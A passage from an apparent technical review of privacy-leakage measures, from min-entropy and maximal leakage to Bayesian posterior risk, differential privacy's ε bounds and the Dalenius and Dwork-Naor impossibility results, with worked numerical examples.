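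Equivocation also gives a lower limit on the average number of guesses an observer needs, but that average can be even more misleading. An observer who keeps guessing until they are right needs about 519,000 guesses per person on average under A and 390,000 under B. A looks safer by this measure because the 99% of people about whom it reveals nothing dominate the average. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss a failure of a different average, the expected fraction of wrong bits. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a long random string is published as it is or with every bit reversed. Any guess the observer makes will have half its bits wrong on average, which is the worst possible score, even though two guesses are always enough to find the string. Equivocation does detect this leak, since only 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

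### Measures based on the chance of a correct guess

Smith's remedy was to measure the threat directly. The Bayes vulnerability of a secret is the probability that an adversary's best single guess is right. Before and after seeing Y, it is

V(X) = max P(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ P(y) max P(x|y)

where both maximums are over the possible values x. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)]

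Mechanism A raises the chance of a correct guess from about one in a million to one in a hundred, a leakage of 13.4 bits. Mechanism B leaks 0.6 bits. By this measure, Smith's program that sometimes prints the whole secret leaks 61 bits, while his other program leaks 9.

A program that always prints all but the last three bits of the secret also leaks 61 bits, and it always leaves the adversary with eight possible values. Smith doubted that one number could rank these two threats. If the adversary can make several guesses, the program that always leaves eight values is worse. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the program that sometimes prints the whole secret may be worse, because the adversary can tell when it has done so and wait until then to guess.

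Smith also noted a problem with repeated releases. Testing whether a secret equals a certain number leaks 1 bit by this measure, and so does testing whether it is larger than that number. Ten equality tests divide the possible secrets into only 11 groups, while ten well-chosen comparisons divide them into 1,024. Adding up the leakage gives 10 bits in both cases, which is exact for the comparisons but far too high for the equality tests.

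A related problem is that mechanisms A and B have equal equivocation after one release but not after ten. If each runs ten times on the same people with fresh randomness, A exposes about 96 people and leaves 18.1 bits of uncertainty on average. B leaves at least 19 bits because it can never reveal more than the first bit of anyone's number.

Different adversaries want different things, and g-leakage allows for this. Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Quantitative Information Flow*, a set of lecture slides, define it with a gain function g(w, x), which is the adversary's payoff from taking action w when the secret is x. The vulnerability is the best expected payoff:

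V_g(X) = max Σ P(x) g(w, x)

with the maximum over actions w. The leakage compares this value before the release with its average after it. For example, let a correct guess earn 1, a wrong guess cost 1 and silence earn nothing. Under mechanism A, the adversary stays silent until a number appears and then collects 1 from each of the ten or so exposed people. Under mechanism B, the adversary never has a good enough reason to speak and earns nothing.

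Shannon's measure fits into the same framework. Suppose the adversary assigns a probability to every possible secret and loses −log₂ of the probability assigned to the true one. The smallest expected loss is the entropy, and seeing Y reduces it by the mutual information. Mutual information is therefore the right measure for an adversary who wants accurate forecasts on average, but a blackmailer is unlikely to have that goal.

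An auditor seldom knows what an adversary wants. Issa and colleagues deal with this by taking the worst case over everything the adversary might wish to guess, including any attribute that depends on the secret. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Y can improve the chance of a correct guess. Despite the enormous number of possible targets, it has a simple formula:

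L(X→Y) = log₂ Σ max P(y | x)

Here the maximum is over secrets x and the sum over observations y. If the leakage is ℓ bits, no adversary's chance of success grows by more than a factor of 2^ℓ. The formula depends on which secrets are possible but not on how likely they are. For A and B, it gives the same 13.4 and 0.6 bits as min-entropy leakage, because all the numbers are equally likely.

However, maximal leakage is still an average over observations. If mechanism A published each number with probability one in a million instead of one in a hundred, its maximal leakage would drop to about 1 bit, meaning that the chance of a correct guess would roughly double on average. Anyone whose number appeared would be just as exposed as before. Issa and colleagues state that they assume either a designer who tolerates a revealing event if it is rare enough or a system that leaks about the same amount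 whatever it outputs.

Pointwise maximal leakage removes this average. For a single observation y, it is

ℓ(X→y) = log₂ max P(x | y) / P(x)

with the maximum again over x. When mechanism A publishes a number, this is 20 bits, however rarely that happens. Mechanism B gives 0.6 bits for every output. The result depends on the prior, and taking the worst case over priors as well leads back to a limit on likelihood ratios. Issa and colleagues show that this is local differential privacy, the version in which each person's data are randomised before anyone collects them. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) points out something that the ordinary guarantee of differential privacy leaves open, namely that an observer can still use correlations in the data to learn about someone.

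These measures are hard to compute for a released model. Issa and colleagues found that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows roughly with the number of possible outputs divided by the probability of the rarest secret. For a training run, the possible outputs are all the sets of weights it might have produced, and an outside auditor has only one sample, the released model.

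### Mutual information with a worst case

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, kept Shannon's quantity but changed what it averages over. If Xᵢ is one person's record and X₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's, they require

I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every person i and every distribution of the data

Conditioning on X₋ᵢ means assuming that the observer already knows all the other records. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) describes this assumption and the maximum over distributions as the main strength of the definition, because differential privacy also assumes an observer this strong and no particular distribution.

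These changes fix two failures of the ordinary average. Suppose a procedure always publishes one particular person's 20-bit number and nothing about the other 999 people. The average leakage is 0.02 bits per person, but Cuff and Yu's measure gives 20 bits. Their measure also gives a full bit for publishing whether the number of "yes" answers in the survey is odd or even, which reveals Alice's answer only to someone who knows all the others.

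Cuff and Yu proved that their condition is equivalent to (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the number of possible records or outputs is limited, in the sense that a sufficiently tight limit of either kind implies a limit of the other. Evfimievski's objection to mutual information still applies, because the measure still averages over observations. Mechanisms A and B both score 0.2 bits under Cuff and Yu's definition, even with the worst person and the worst distribution. This is consistent with the equivalence because (ε, δ)-differential privacy also permits mechanism A, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

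| Measure | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 19.8 bits | 19.8 bits |
| Cuff and Yu's mutual information | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Average number of guesses needed | 519,000 | 390,000 |
| Chance that a single guess is right | 1 in 100 | 1 in 693,000 |
| Min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage | 13.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Pointwise maximal leakage, worst observation | 20 bits | 0.6 bits |
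| Largest factor on the odds | no limit | 3.1 |

A limit on mutual information excludes mechanism A only if it is very tight. Pinsker's inequality implies that a limit of m nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) guarantees a δ of at most √(2m). The 0.2 bits of A and B guarantee only that δ is below 0.53. Guaranteeing a δ of at most one in a million this way would require a limit of half a trillionth of a nat.

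The relation is even looser for a whole database. According to *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011), differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the mutual information between the output and a database of n entries to the order of ε × n. When δ is above zero, even if it is exponentially small, there is no effective limit. The mutual information for a whole database can therefore be large even when each individual has a strong guarantee, so a large figure doesn't show that any particular person is exposed.

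### Averages over assumed data

A privacy guarantee can also average over possible datasets. Differential privacy protects a person whatever the rest of the database contains, but many researchers have tried to relax it by assuming that the data come from some reasonable distribution. Steinke and Ullman (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* that this confuses two kinds of assumption, because a distribution is an assumption about nature in ordinary statistics but becomes an assumption about what the adversary knows in a definition of privacy.

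In one of their examples, a company's managers find out that two people on the staff have illnesses that are costly to treat. Nobody can tell from the number alone who the two are, but if the managers remember that it was one before you joined, they may infer that you are the second. Such information can arrive at any time, and nobody can retract a leak as they might a mistaken study.

Outliers cause a similar problem. The average of many ordinary values changes little when one person joins, so a designer who assumes there are no outliers will add little noise. In a hypothetical example from Steinke and Ullman, the average wealth of a hundred Amazon employees who have tested positive for COVID-19 is more than a billion dollars, which suggests that Jeff Bezos is among them.

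Their strongest example works even if the assumption about the data is perfectly correct. Suppose a database has 100 people, each with 10,000 traits and one secret label, all recorded as +1 or −1 and all as random as coin tosses. An analyst chooses a weight wⱼ for each trait and receives

q = Σᵢ labelᵢ × Σⱼ wⱼ × traitᵢⱼ

This is close to how someone would check how well the traits predict the label. If the analyst picks weights of +1 and −1 without knowing anyone's traits, a single person typically changes the answer by about 100, the square root of 10,000. A designer who relies on the average case would therefore add about that much noise.

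Now suppose the analyst knows Alice's traits and uses them as the weights. All her products then have the same sign, so she contributes +10,000 or −10,000 to the sum, depending on her label. The other 99 people together contribute a random amount, typically about 1,000 in either direction. The sign of the answer therefore reveals Alice's label almost with certainty, and noise of size 100 is too small to hide it. Noise calibrated to the worst case would be about 10,000 and would stop the attack. The analyst doesn't need Alice's exact traits, and with genetic data a relative's might be enough.

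Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about the data to show that a statistic is accurate, but not to guarantee privacy. If an assumption turns out to be false, the statistic may be poor, but nobody has been exposed. They also allow that average-case privacy may be useful in particular applications, provided someone justifies the assumptions about the adversary. This would be difficult for a model trained on web text, since the adversary may be a relative or colleague who knows much of what the text says about a person.

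### When an average is enough

A strict worst-case measure can rate very different risks as equal. A login page reveals the whole password to anyone who guesses it, so a measure that considers only the most revealing output rates it as badly as a page that displays the password to everyone. Yet if the password is one of a million equally likely ones, a single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it, which most people would accept. Smith rejected one worst-case measure because it treated two such pages alike.

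Differential privacy also allows a small chance of full exposure whenever δ is above zero, so the disagreement is partly about how rare full exposure must be. The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data set, so that full exposure is unlikely to happen to even one of them. An equivocation of 19.8 bits out of 20 could still mean that one person in a hundred is fully exposed.

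An average is also adequate when every observation reveals about the same amount, as with mechanism B. The designer of a noise mechanism can check this from its probabilities. For such mechanisms, it matters little whether one uses Shannon entropy or min-entropy, a choice that *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes as the subject of a long-standing debate. Training on personal text is unlikely to meet this condition, because some passages are repeated or unusual, and a model may memorise them while retaining almost nothing specific about the rest.

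Mutual information is more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. Issa and colleagues prove that it never exceeds maximal leakage, so if an auditor could establish that a release carried 15 bits of mutual information about a 20-bit secret, some adversary's chance of a correct guess would have risen by a factor of at least 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. A low figure does not rule out a large increase, since mechanism A has a mutual information of only 0.2 bits but raises the chance of a correct guess by a factor of more than 10,000.

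## How do Bayesian measures define a loss of privacy?

Mutual information and maximal leakage describe a release as a whole. A Bayesian measure usually describes one observer's belief about one fact concerning one person, which is closer to what people want to know about their own exposure. But at least five different quantities are called posterior risk, and the choice among them can change which of two releases is rated worse.

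### Five quantities that can disagree

Let p be an observer's prior probability that a person has some attribute, and let q be the posterior after the observer has seen the release. Four of the quantities need only these two numbers:

- the posterior itself, q
- its difference from the prior, q − p
- its ratio to the prior, q / p
- the odds ratio, [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The fifth is the Bayes risk. It also needs a loss function d(x, x̂), which gives the observer's cost of guessing x̂ when the truth is x. After an observation y, the best guess has an expected loss of

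R(y) = min Σ P(x | y) d(x, x̂)

where the minimum is over guesses x̂ and the sum over possible values x. The Bayes risk is the average of R(y) over everything the observer might see. Rebollo-Monedero, Parra-Arnau and colleagues (2011), in *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error*, proposed this expected loss as a general definition of privacy, so a lower Bayes risk means less privacy. If every wrong guess costs 1, it is the probability that the best guess is wrong.

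Suppose a hospital makes two releases that each flag some patients' names. The first concerns a disease that 1% of patients have. It flags 50% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who don't. The second concerns high blood pressure, which half the patients have. It flags 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. An observer sees a flag beside a patient's name in each release.

| Quantity | Rare disease | High blood pressure |
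|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 50% |
| Posterior after a flag | 9.2% | 80% |
| Difference | 8.2 points | 30 points |
| Ratio | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Odds ratio | 10 | 4 |
| Bayes risk, all errors cost 1 | 0.01 before, 0.01 after | 0.50 before, 0.20 after |
| Bayes risk, a missed case costs 50 | 0.50 before, 0.30 after | 0.50 before, 0.50 after |

The blood pressure release is worse by the posterior and the difference, and the disease release is worse by the ratio and the odds ratio. Which is worse by the Bayes risk depends on the observer's losses. An observer who only wants to be right gains nothing from the disease release, because "healthy" remains the best guess about everyone, flagged or not. An insurer that loses 50 times as much by missing a case as by suspecting a healthy person gains from the disease release. It gains nothing from the blood pressure release, because it would treat every patient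 as having high blood pressure with or without the flags.

Each quantity has a weakness. The ratio depends on whether the question is about illness or health. If the belief that a patient is ill rises from 90% to 99.9%, the ratio is only 1.11, but the belief that the patient is healthy has fallen by a factor of 100. The odds ratio is 111 for illness and 1/111 for health, so the size of the change is the same either way. It also equals the likelihood ratio, so an auditor can report it without knowing what the observer believed beforehand. However, it doesn't measure how strongly the observer now suspects that the patient is ill.

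*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites an objection to relative measures by the economist Joseph Hotz and others, that people may care much more about a small increase in an already high risk than about a large relative increase in a risk that stays tiny. For example, few people would treat someone differently because a belief about them rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. The difference between posterior and prior addresses this concern better, although the insurer in the example shows that a posterior of 9% can be enough to act on.

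The Bayes risk is the only one of the five that accounts for what the observer wants, and its loss function can also reflect how close a guess is to the true value. In the earlier salary example, the intruder had 1 bit of uncertainty about Layla's salary (107,000 or 50,000) and 1 bit about Qays's (80,000 or 77,000). If the loss is the size of the error and both values are equally likely, the expected loss is 28,500 for Layla and 1,500 for Qays.

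But the Bayes risk is an average over observations, so it can hide rare exposures, as equivocation does. Under mechanism A, which publishes 1% of people's numbers, the observer's average error stays at about 99%. Rebollo-Monedero and colleagues therefore also define a worst-case version, the smallest R(y) over all observations, which is zero for mechanism A. However, R(y) can rise when an observation reveals sensitive information. The best guess about a patient flagged for the rare disease is still "healthy", but the chance that this guess is wrong rises from 1% to 9.2%, so by this measure the flag improves the patient's privacy.

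### Why a high posterior proves nothing by itself

McClure and Reiter argued in 2012 that a posterior cannot measure the risk of a release unless one also accounts for what the observer knew before. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compare the posterior with the prior for this reason in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*. For example, if a man's colleagues are already 95% sure that he has diabetes and then read an unrelated report, their posterior is still 95%, even though the report revealed nothing about him.

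The accuracy of an attack can mislead in the same way as the count of correct digits on Shannon's noisy line. If 1% of people have a disease, an attacker who guesses that nobody has it is right 99% of the time without using a model.

Still, the posterior matters to the person, because employers and insurers act on what they believe, not on how much that belief has changed. An auditor who reports both p and q lets readers calculate the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio. Even a large change doesn't prove that the person's own record caused it, since the observer may have learned a general fact.

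### From disclosure statistics to semantic privacy

Statisticians who publish official data have long interpreted disclosure risk as a change from prior to posterior. Kazan and colleagues trace this line of research back to work such as Duncan and Lambert's in 1986, and say that people trained in it have decades of experience interpreting risk this way.

Computer scientists arrived at a similar idea by asking how much noise a database must add to its answers. Dinur and Nissim (2003) considered a database that holds one yes-or-no fact about each of n people and tells an analyst roughly how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". As Dwork and colleagues recount, an analyst who can ask unlimited questions can reconstruct almost the whole database unless the noise in each answer is large. The noise must be on the order of √n, or about 1,000 for a million people, to stop an analyst with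 realistic computing power, and on the order of n, which makes the answers useless, to stop one with unlimited computing power.

Dinur and Nissim, Dwork and Nissim (2004), and Blum and colleagues (2005) showed that limiting the number of questions avoids this. If the number of questions grows more slowly than n, noise smaller than √n is enough, which is less than the sampling error a statistician would expect anyway. They defined privacy by how an observer's confidence about one person's data changed as the answers accumulated. They modeled their definitions on semantic security, the cryptographic notion descended from perfect secrecy, and allowed a large loss of privacy if its probability was negligible.

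In 2006, Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith replaced this tracking of confidence with differential privacy's limit on output probabilities. That made the analysis much simpler, because the limits for successive answers add up. But the limit doesn't directly describe what an observer may learn, so they also gave an equivalent Bayesian definition, semantic privacy.

Suppose the observer already knows the records x₀ and is uncertain about the rest of the data, X₁, which contains at most k records. A mechanism M is semantically private if, for every x₀, every prior over X₁, every possible value x₁ and every output t,

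e^(−ε) ≤ P(X₁ = x₁ | M(x₀ ∪ X₁) = t) / P(X₁ = x₁) ≤ e^ε

This is a limit on the ratio of posterior to prior. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals the probability of t under x₁ divided by the prior-weighted average of the probability of t under all the candidates. If differential privacy keeps the probability of t under each candidate within a factor of e^ε of its probability under x₁, the average is within that factor too.

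The converse proof uses an observer who considers only two candidates and gives the first a very small prior. The average probability of t is then almost equal to its probability under the second candidate, so the first candidate's ratio of posterior to prior approaches the likelihood ratio. A limit on the posterior-to-prior ratio that holds for every prior therefore also limits the likelihood ratio.

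The proof requires every pair of candidate datasets to be neighbours. They are if the observer knows what Alice's record would contain and is unsure only whether the dataset includes it. If the observer knows that Alice took part but not what she answered, changing one candidate into another means removing one record and adding a different one. Under a definition that counts the removal and the addition as separate changes, the limit becomes e^(2ε). An auditor who translates ε into a change of belief therefore has to check which definition of neighbour the developer's guarantee uses.

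### What the definition assumes about the prior

Semantic privacy allows any prior over the unknown records but requires the observer to be certain about all the others. When people's records depend on each other, limits derived for someone who knows all but one record do not apply to every adversary, although that observer seems the most dangerous possible and Sørensen and colleagues write that such limits apply to any adversary.

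In a hypothetical household of ten, either everyone has flu or everyone is healthy. A clinic publishes its number of flu cases with noise that satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.5. An observer who knows nine of the household's results already knows the tenth and learns nothing from the published number. An observer who knows none of the results, but knows they must all be the same, can learn much more, because the two possible counts differ by ten. This observer's odds can change by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, which is enough to raise a 50% belief that the household has flu to 99.3%.

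Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the change from prior to posterior needs some assumption about the prior. Kazan and colleagues identify two common assumptions. One is that the observer knows everyone else's data, as in semantic privacy. The other is that the records are independent of each other, which they consider unreasonable for a contagious disease. A posterior-to-posterior comparison avoids both assumptions by using another posterior, instead of the prior, as the baseline.

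### What a given ε allows

Once one of these assumptions holds, the limit on an observer's belief follows in two steps. If δ = 0, a release can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so

q / (1 − q) ≤ e^ε × p / (1 − p)

Solving for q gives

q ≤ p e^ε / (1 − p + p e^ε)

The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit of p / (p + (1 − p) e^ε).

| ε | From a prior of 1% | From 10% | From 50% | Largest possible rise |
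|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% | 24 points |
| 2 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% | 46 points |
| 4 | 36% | 86% | 98% | 76 points |
| 8 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 96 points |

At ε = 1, a rare attribute remains improbable whatever the release contains, but at ε = 8 the guarantee allows a release to turn a 1% suspicion into near certainty. A particular mechanism may reveal much less than these upper limits, but some mechanisms reach them. In randomised response, an old survey technique, each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 1, people tell the truth 73% of the time. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a person's true answer is "yes", hearing "yes" raises that to 73%, the upper limit.

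The last column comes from a result of Kazan and colleagues. No observer's belief can rise or fall by more than

(e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1)

The rise from prior to posterior is largest when the prior p is 1 / (1 + e^(ε/2)), which makes the posterior 1 − p. At ε = 2 the belief rises from 27% to 73%, and at ε = 8 from 1.8% to 98.2%. The ratio of posterior to prior, however, is largest for observers whose prior is close to zero. An auditor who tests only one prior, such as 50%, can therefore miss the worst case by either measure.

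Kazan and colleagues also prove that, for an observer who knows everyone else's data, differential privacy with δ = 0 is equivalent to a limit on the posterior, on its ratio to the prior or on its difference from the prior, provided the limit holds for every dataset, person and prior. These quantities disagreed about the hospital's two releases because each release had one particular prior. When a designer requires a limit for all priors, the choice of quantity affects only how the guarantee is presented. The choice still matters to someone who examines one model's effect on one belief, as it did for the hospital's patients.

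### When the limit can fail

In practice most guarantees have a δ above zero, and the limits can then fail. Kazan and Reiter (2024) had worked out limits for δ = 0 under the assumption of independent records. They proposed that an organisation first decide what ratio of posterior to prior it would accept for observers with different priors, and then calculate the largest ε that respects this. Kazan's doctoral thesis (2025) extended the limits to δ above zero, where they hold only with a certain probability. Kazan and colleagues give the relation. For any failure probability δ′ greater than δ, the limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ′ if one replaces ε with

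ε′ = ln[(δ′ e^ε + δ) / (δ′ − δ)]

Let B be the set of outputs that raise the odds by a factor of more than e^(ε′). Differential privacy requires that the probability of B with the record be at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus δ. By the choice of B, its probability without the record is less than e^(−ε′) times its probability with it. Together, these bounds imply that B has a probability of at most δ / (1 − e^(ε−ε′)). The outputs that lower the odds too far add a smaller term of the same kind.

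With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, if a 1% chance of failure is allowed, the odds can change by at most a factor of 2.7, practically the same limit as with δ = 0. The limit rises to a factor of 6.4 if the allowed chance of failure is two in a million, and to about 40 if it is 1.1 in a million. A 1% failure rate is high, though, for a guarantee that has to cover millions of people.

Kazan and colleagues apply the formula to a government agency that publishes monthly statistics about a restricted database. The agency wants to be 99% sure that, over a year, nobody's belief that a given person has access rises by more than 20 percentage points. This allows a total ε of 0.81. Dividing this by twelve gives an ε of 0.068 a month. Allowing a small δ and using a more exact rule for combining releases raises the monthly ε to 0.135.

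In another, less reassuring example, a company publishes statistics about its subscribers every day with what looks like a strict daily guarantee, and an observer starts out 50% sure that someone is a subscriber. The upper limit on the observer's belief, which holds with 99% probability, reaches 83% after a week and 96% after a month, and passes 99% after 58 days. These figures are worst cases, not predictions, but they show how weak a daily guarantee becomes for someone whose data stay in the database all year.

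Sørensen and colleagues extended the limits to datasets of a fixed size, in which neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one person with another. The observer knows all but one member of the dataset and wants to know whether a particular person is the remaining member. For each person who could be that member instead, there is a separate set of outputs for which the limit might fail. The sum of these failure probabilities can exceed 1, which guarantees nothing, so the researchers derived an exact formula for the combined set when the mechanism adds Gaussian noise.

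They then simulated how often the limits fail. They drew 1,000 artificial populations of 100 people, selected a dataset from each and added noise to it a million times. With 90 people in the dataset and ε between 0.2 and 2, the theoretical maximum failure rate averaged about 1.5%, and the simulated rate was about a hundred times lower. At ε = 1, the simulated rate was about 7 in 100,000.

The simulations suggest that the protection may be much stronger in practice than the theory guarantees, but they are less reassuring about membership inference. When there are several alternatives to the suspected person, an output that is very improbable under one of them may still be fairly probable under others, which makes an extreme change of belief less likely. When the dataset contained 99 of the 100 people, only one alternative remained, and the simulated failure rate matched the theoretical maximum.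 An observer who knows everything except whether a particular record is in the data is also comparing just two possibilities, so the benefit of having several alternatives is lost. The simulations also used values of δ of at least 0.08, far above those in real use, because smaller ones would have required too much computation.

### Choosing a release by its consequences

Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026) build on the Bayes risk instead in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy*. They object that differential privacy sets a threshold without ranking the mechanisms that meet it, ignores what the data will be used for, and can require more noise than a realistic threat would justify because it analyses the worst case.

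In their framework, Alice decides how to release some data. Bob, a statistician, wants to learn about the population, and Eve wants to learn something sensitive about the data themselves. Alice chooses the release that minimises

R_A = R_B − λ R_E

where R_B and R_E are Bob's and Eve's Bayes risks and λ is the weight that Alice gives to privacy. By default, they set λ so that publishing everything and publishing nothing score the same.

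Alice must judge a whole rule for releasing data, not just one output. A rule such as "publish the data unless that would help Eve" may protect nobody, because Eve knows the rule and can learn from Alice's decision not to publish.

In one of their examples, Alice has five measurements from a population. Bob wants to know whether the population mean is above zero, and Eve wants to know whether the largest measurement is above 2. If Alice tailors her release to Bob's question by publishing only the answer he would have reached from the full data, Bob is wrong 13% of the time, the same as if he had seen all five measurements. Eve is wrong 24% of the time, the same as if she had seen nothing. None of the noisy releases in the comparison keeps both Bob's error this low and Eve's this high.

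This release fails differential privacy at any ε because it involves no randomness. The caution that Bell and colleagues criticise as excessive can be justified if Eve already knows some of the data. Suppose she knows four of the measurements, none above 2, and they add up to −2. Bob's answer depends only on whether the total of all five is above zero, which is true exactly when the fifth is above 2, so the single published bit fully answers Eve's question. Differential privacy assumes an observer who already holds part of the data, whereas Bell and colleagues list such observers among the challenges for future work.

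Their coin-toss example, which they present as a medical study, exposes a more serious difficulty. A patient comes from one of two equally likely populations. Nobody in the first has a sensitive condition, and half the people in the second do, so the patient has a 25% chance of having it. Bob wants to know which population the patient comes from. Eve wants to know whether the patient is ill, and loses 10 if she misses a case and 1 if she wrongly suspects a healthy person. Without any release, she assumes the patient is ill, with an expected loss of 0.75.

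The best release by Alice's criterion uses two signals. A healthy patient always produces the first. A patient with the condition produces the second 70% of the time and the first otherwise. The second signal therefore reveals the condition with certainty, and it occurs with probability 17.5%. Yet Eve's Bayes risk is still 0.75, because she had already assumed that the patient had the condition and the second signal only confirms it. By this measure, no privacy is lost. But when the second signal appears, the probability of the condition rises 75 points, from a prior of 25% to a posterior of 100%, and the odds ratio is infinite.

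The best version of randomised response in the same example satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1.2. It also leaves Eve's risk at 0.75 and never raises her belief above 53%. Bob is wrong 36.5% of the time with it. The release that is best by Alice's criterion lowers his error rate to 32.5%, but it fully exposes most of the patients who have the condition.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could in theory justify large leaks when the data are useful enough, and they recommend choosing a loss function that is sensitive to the harms in question. For example, if Eve's loss depended on the exact probability she assigned to the truth, the second signal would count against Alice. But with the logarithmic loss that yields Shannon's equivocation, a rare enough exposure again has almost no effect on the average.

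Their complaint that differential privacy doesn't rank mechanisms is fair, and the coin example suggests that a designer could combine the two approaches by considering only mechanisms with an acceptable ε and using the Bayes risks to choose among them. Bell and colleagues also show that differential privacy limits Eve's success. If she starts out thinking two neighbouring datasets are equally likely, her best guess is wrong with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1 and 0.03% at ε = 8. This bound can't hold for every prior, although they describe it that way. An observer who thinks an attribute is 1% likely can guess that it is absent and be wrong only 1% of the time before seeing anything. For a general prior p, the minimum error is the smallest of p, 1 − p and 1 / (1 + e^ε).

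The framework also requires Alice to specify who Eve is. A hospital that publishes one table may be able to do this, but the developer of a model trained on web text faces many possible observers with different priors and aims. Bell and colleagues suggest evaluating a release under a range of priors and losses and taking the worst result, but this brings back much of the worst-case reasoning they set out to avoid.

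## Does learning a general fact about people like you count as a loss of your privacy?

In 1977, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius defined disclosure in a way that extends the idea of Shannon's perfect secrecy to published statistics. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Data Disclosure*, he held that a release discloses something whenever it lets anyone estimate a fact about a known person more accurately than they could without it. Official statisticians kept the idea. The US National Research Council's report on government data, *Private Lives and Public Policies* (1993), counts such improved estimates as "inferential disclosure", alongside releases that identify someone or reveal a sensitive fact outright.

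As a rule for publishers, this means a release should reveal nothing about a person that an observer could not have learned without it. A study that links smoking to lung cancer breaks this rule for every smoker, including those who never took part. So does a language model that has learned which symptoms go with which diseases. Either such knowledge invades the privacy of everyone it applies to, or the rule is too strict.

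### Why a useful release cannot follow the rule

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that practically any release worth publishing can let someone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can infer little about her height from this until they look up the average. Then they know her height exactly, even if she isn't in the database.

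The general proof has four premises:

1. The release is useful. It answers, at least roughly, a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, and the observer could not have predicted the answers. Without this premise, a publisher could satisfy Dalenius by releasing random noise.
2. There is something to protect. For nearly every possible database, there is some string of ℓ bits that would count as a breach if the observer produced it.
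3. The release does not give the secret away by itself. An observer with no other information produces a breach with a probability of at most μ, which is small.
4. The observer may have auxiliary information, meaning anything learned elsewhere. In the proof, it comes from an informant who knows the database.

The informant uses the useful answers, w, as the key of a one-time pad. Using a random seed s, the informant extracts from w a string r of ℓ almost perfectly random bits. The informant then tells the observer s and y ⊕ r, where y is the secret and y ⊕ r is y with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1. This hint looks like noise to someone without the release, but someone who has the release can work out w, then r, and then y.

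In the simplest version, a hospital is about to publish whether a drug works, and an observer considers both results equally likely. A friend who has seen the data tells the observer that Alice has HIV if the drug works and doesn't have it if the drug fails. This hint doesn't change the observer's belief about Alice, because it is equally likely to be true whether or not she has HIV. When the hospital publishes the result, the observer learns her status for certain.

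With the release, the observer succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of the right length. With only the hint, the probability is at most μ + η + 2^(−ℓ), where η measures how far r is from perfectly random. The release therefore raises the chance of a breach by at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^(−ℓ))

which is close to 1 when all four terms are small.

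Adding noise to the release does not prevent this. Dwork and Naor extend the proof to approximate answers with a tool called a fuzzy extractor, which recovers the same random bits from any two sets of answers that are similar enough. The attack also needs little computing power if the secret is easy to find in the data. Dwork and Naor admit that their informant is "arguably contrived". They conclude that any promise about disclosure must account for what observers may already know, but not that publishers should stop trying to limit disclosure.

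In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved what they called a no-free-lunch theorem, which needs neither the informant nor the cryptography. Suppose two possible databases differ in the secret, and the release lets an observer tell them apart with a probability of at least 1 − η. If the observer initially considers the two equally likely and rules out all others, the release raises their chance of guessing the secret from 50% to at least 1 − η.

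Differentially private releases are no exception. For example, a clinic publishes how many of its 1,000 patients have a disease, after adding Laplace noise with ε = 0.1. An observer believes that either 300 patients have the disease and Alice is one of them, or 500 have it and she isn't. The noise is usually around 10, so the observer can tell from the published number which is true, and therefore whether Alice has the disease, 99.998% of the time. Yet changing only her record would alter the probability of any output by at most a factor of about 1.1.

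Few people hold a prior that odd, but anyone who doesn't know whether smoking causes cancer holds a milder version of it. If such a person learns that many smokers in a database are ill, they will raise their estimate of any particular smoker's risk. The theorem therefore covers ordinary scientific learning as well as strange coincidences.

### Comparing with a release that leaves the person out

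Dwork and Naor still require usefulness and accept that observers have outside knowledge, but they change the definition of a breach. Under differential privacy, someone may still learn Terry Gross's height, but her own record will make little difference to whether they do. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover her, her chance of getting coverage is about the same with or without her record in it.

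The first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed American volunteers until 1972, shows why this is a reasonable place to draw the line. Kifer and colleagues point out that an insurer can use its findings to reach unwelcome conclusions about a chain smoker born years after the study ended. The study can't have leaked that smoker's data, because the researchers never had them.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith turned the comparison into a definition. Let b be an observer's prior over entire datasets, M the randomised procedure and t its output. The observer's posterior for a dataset x is

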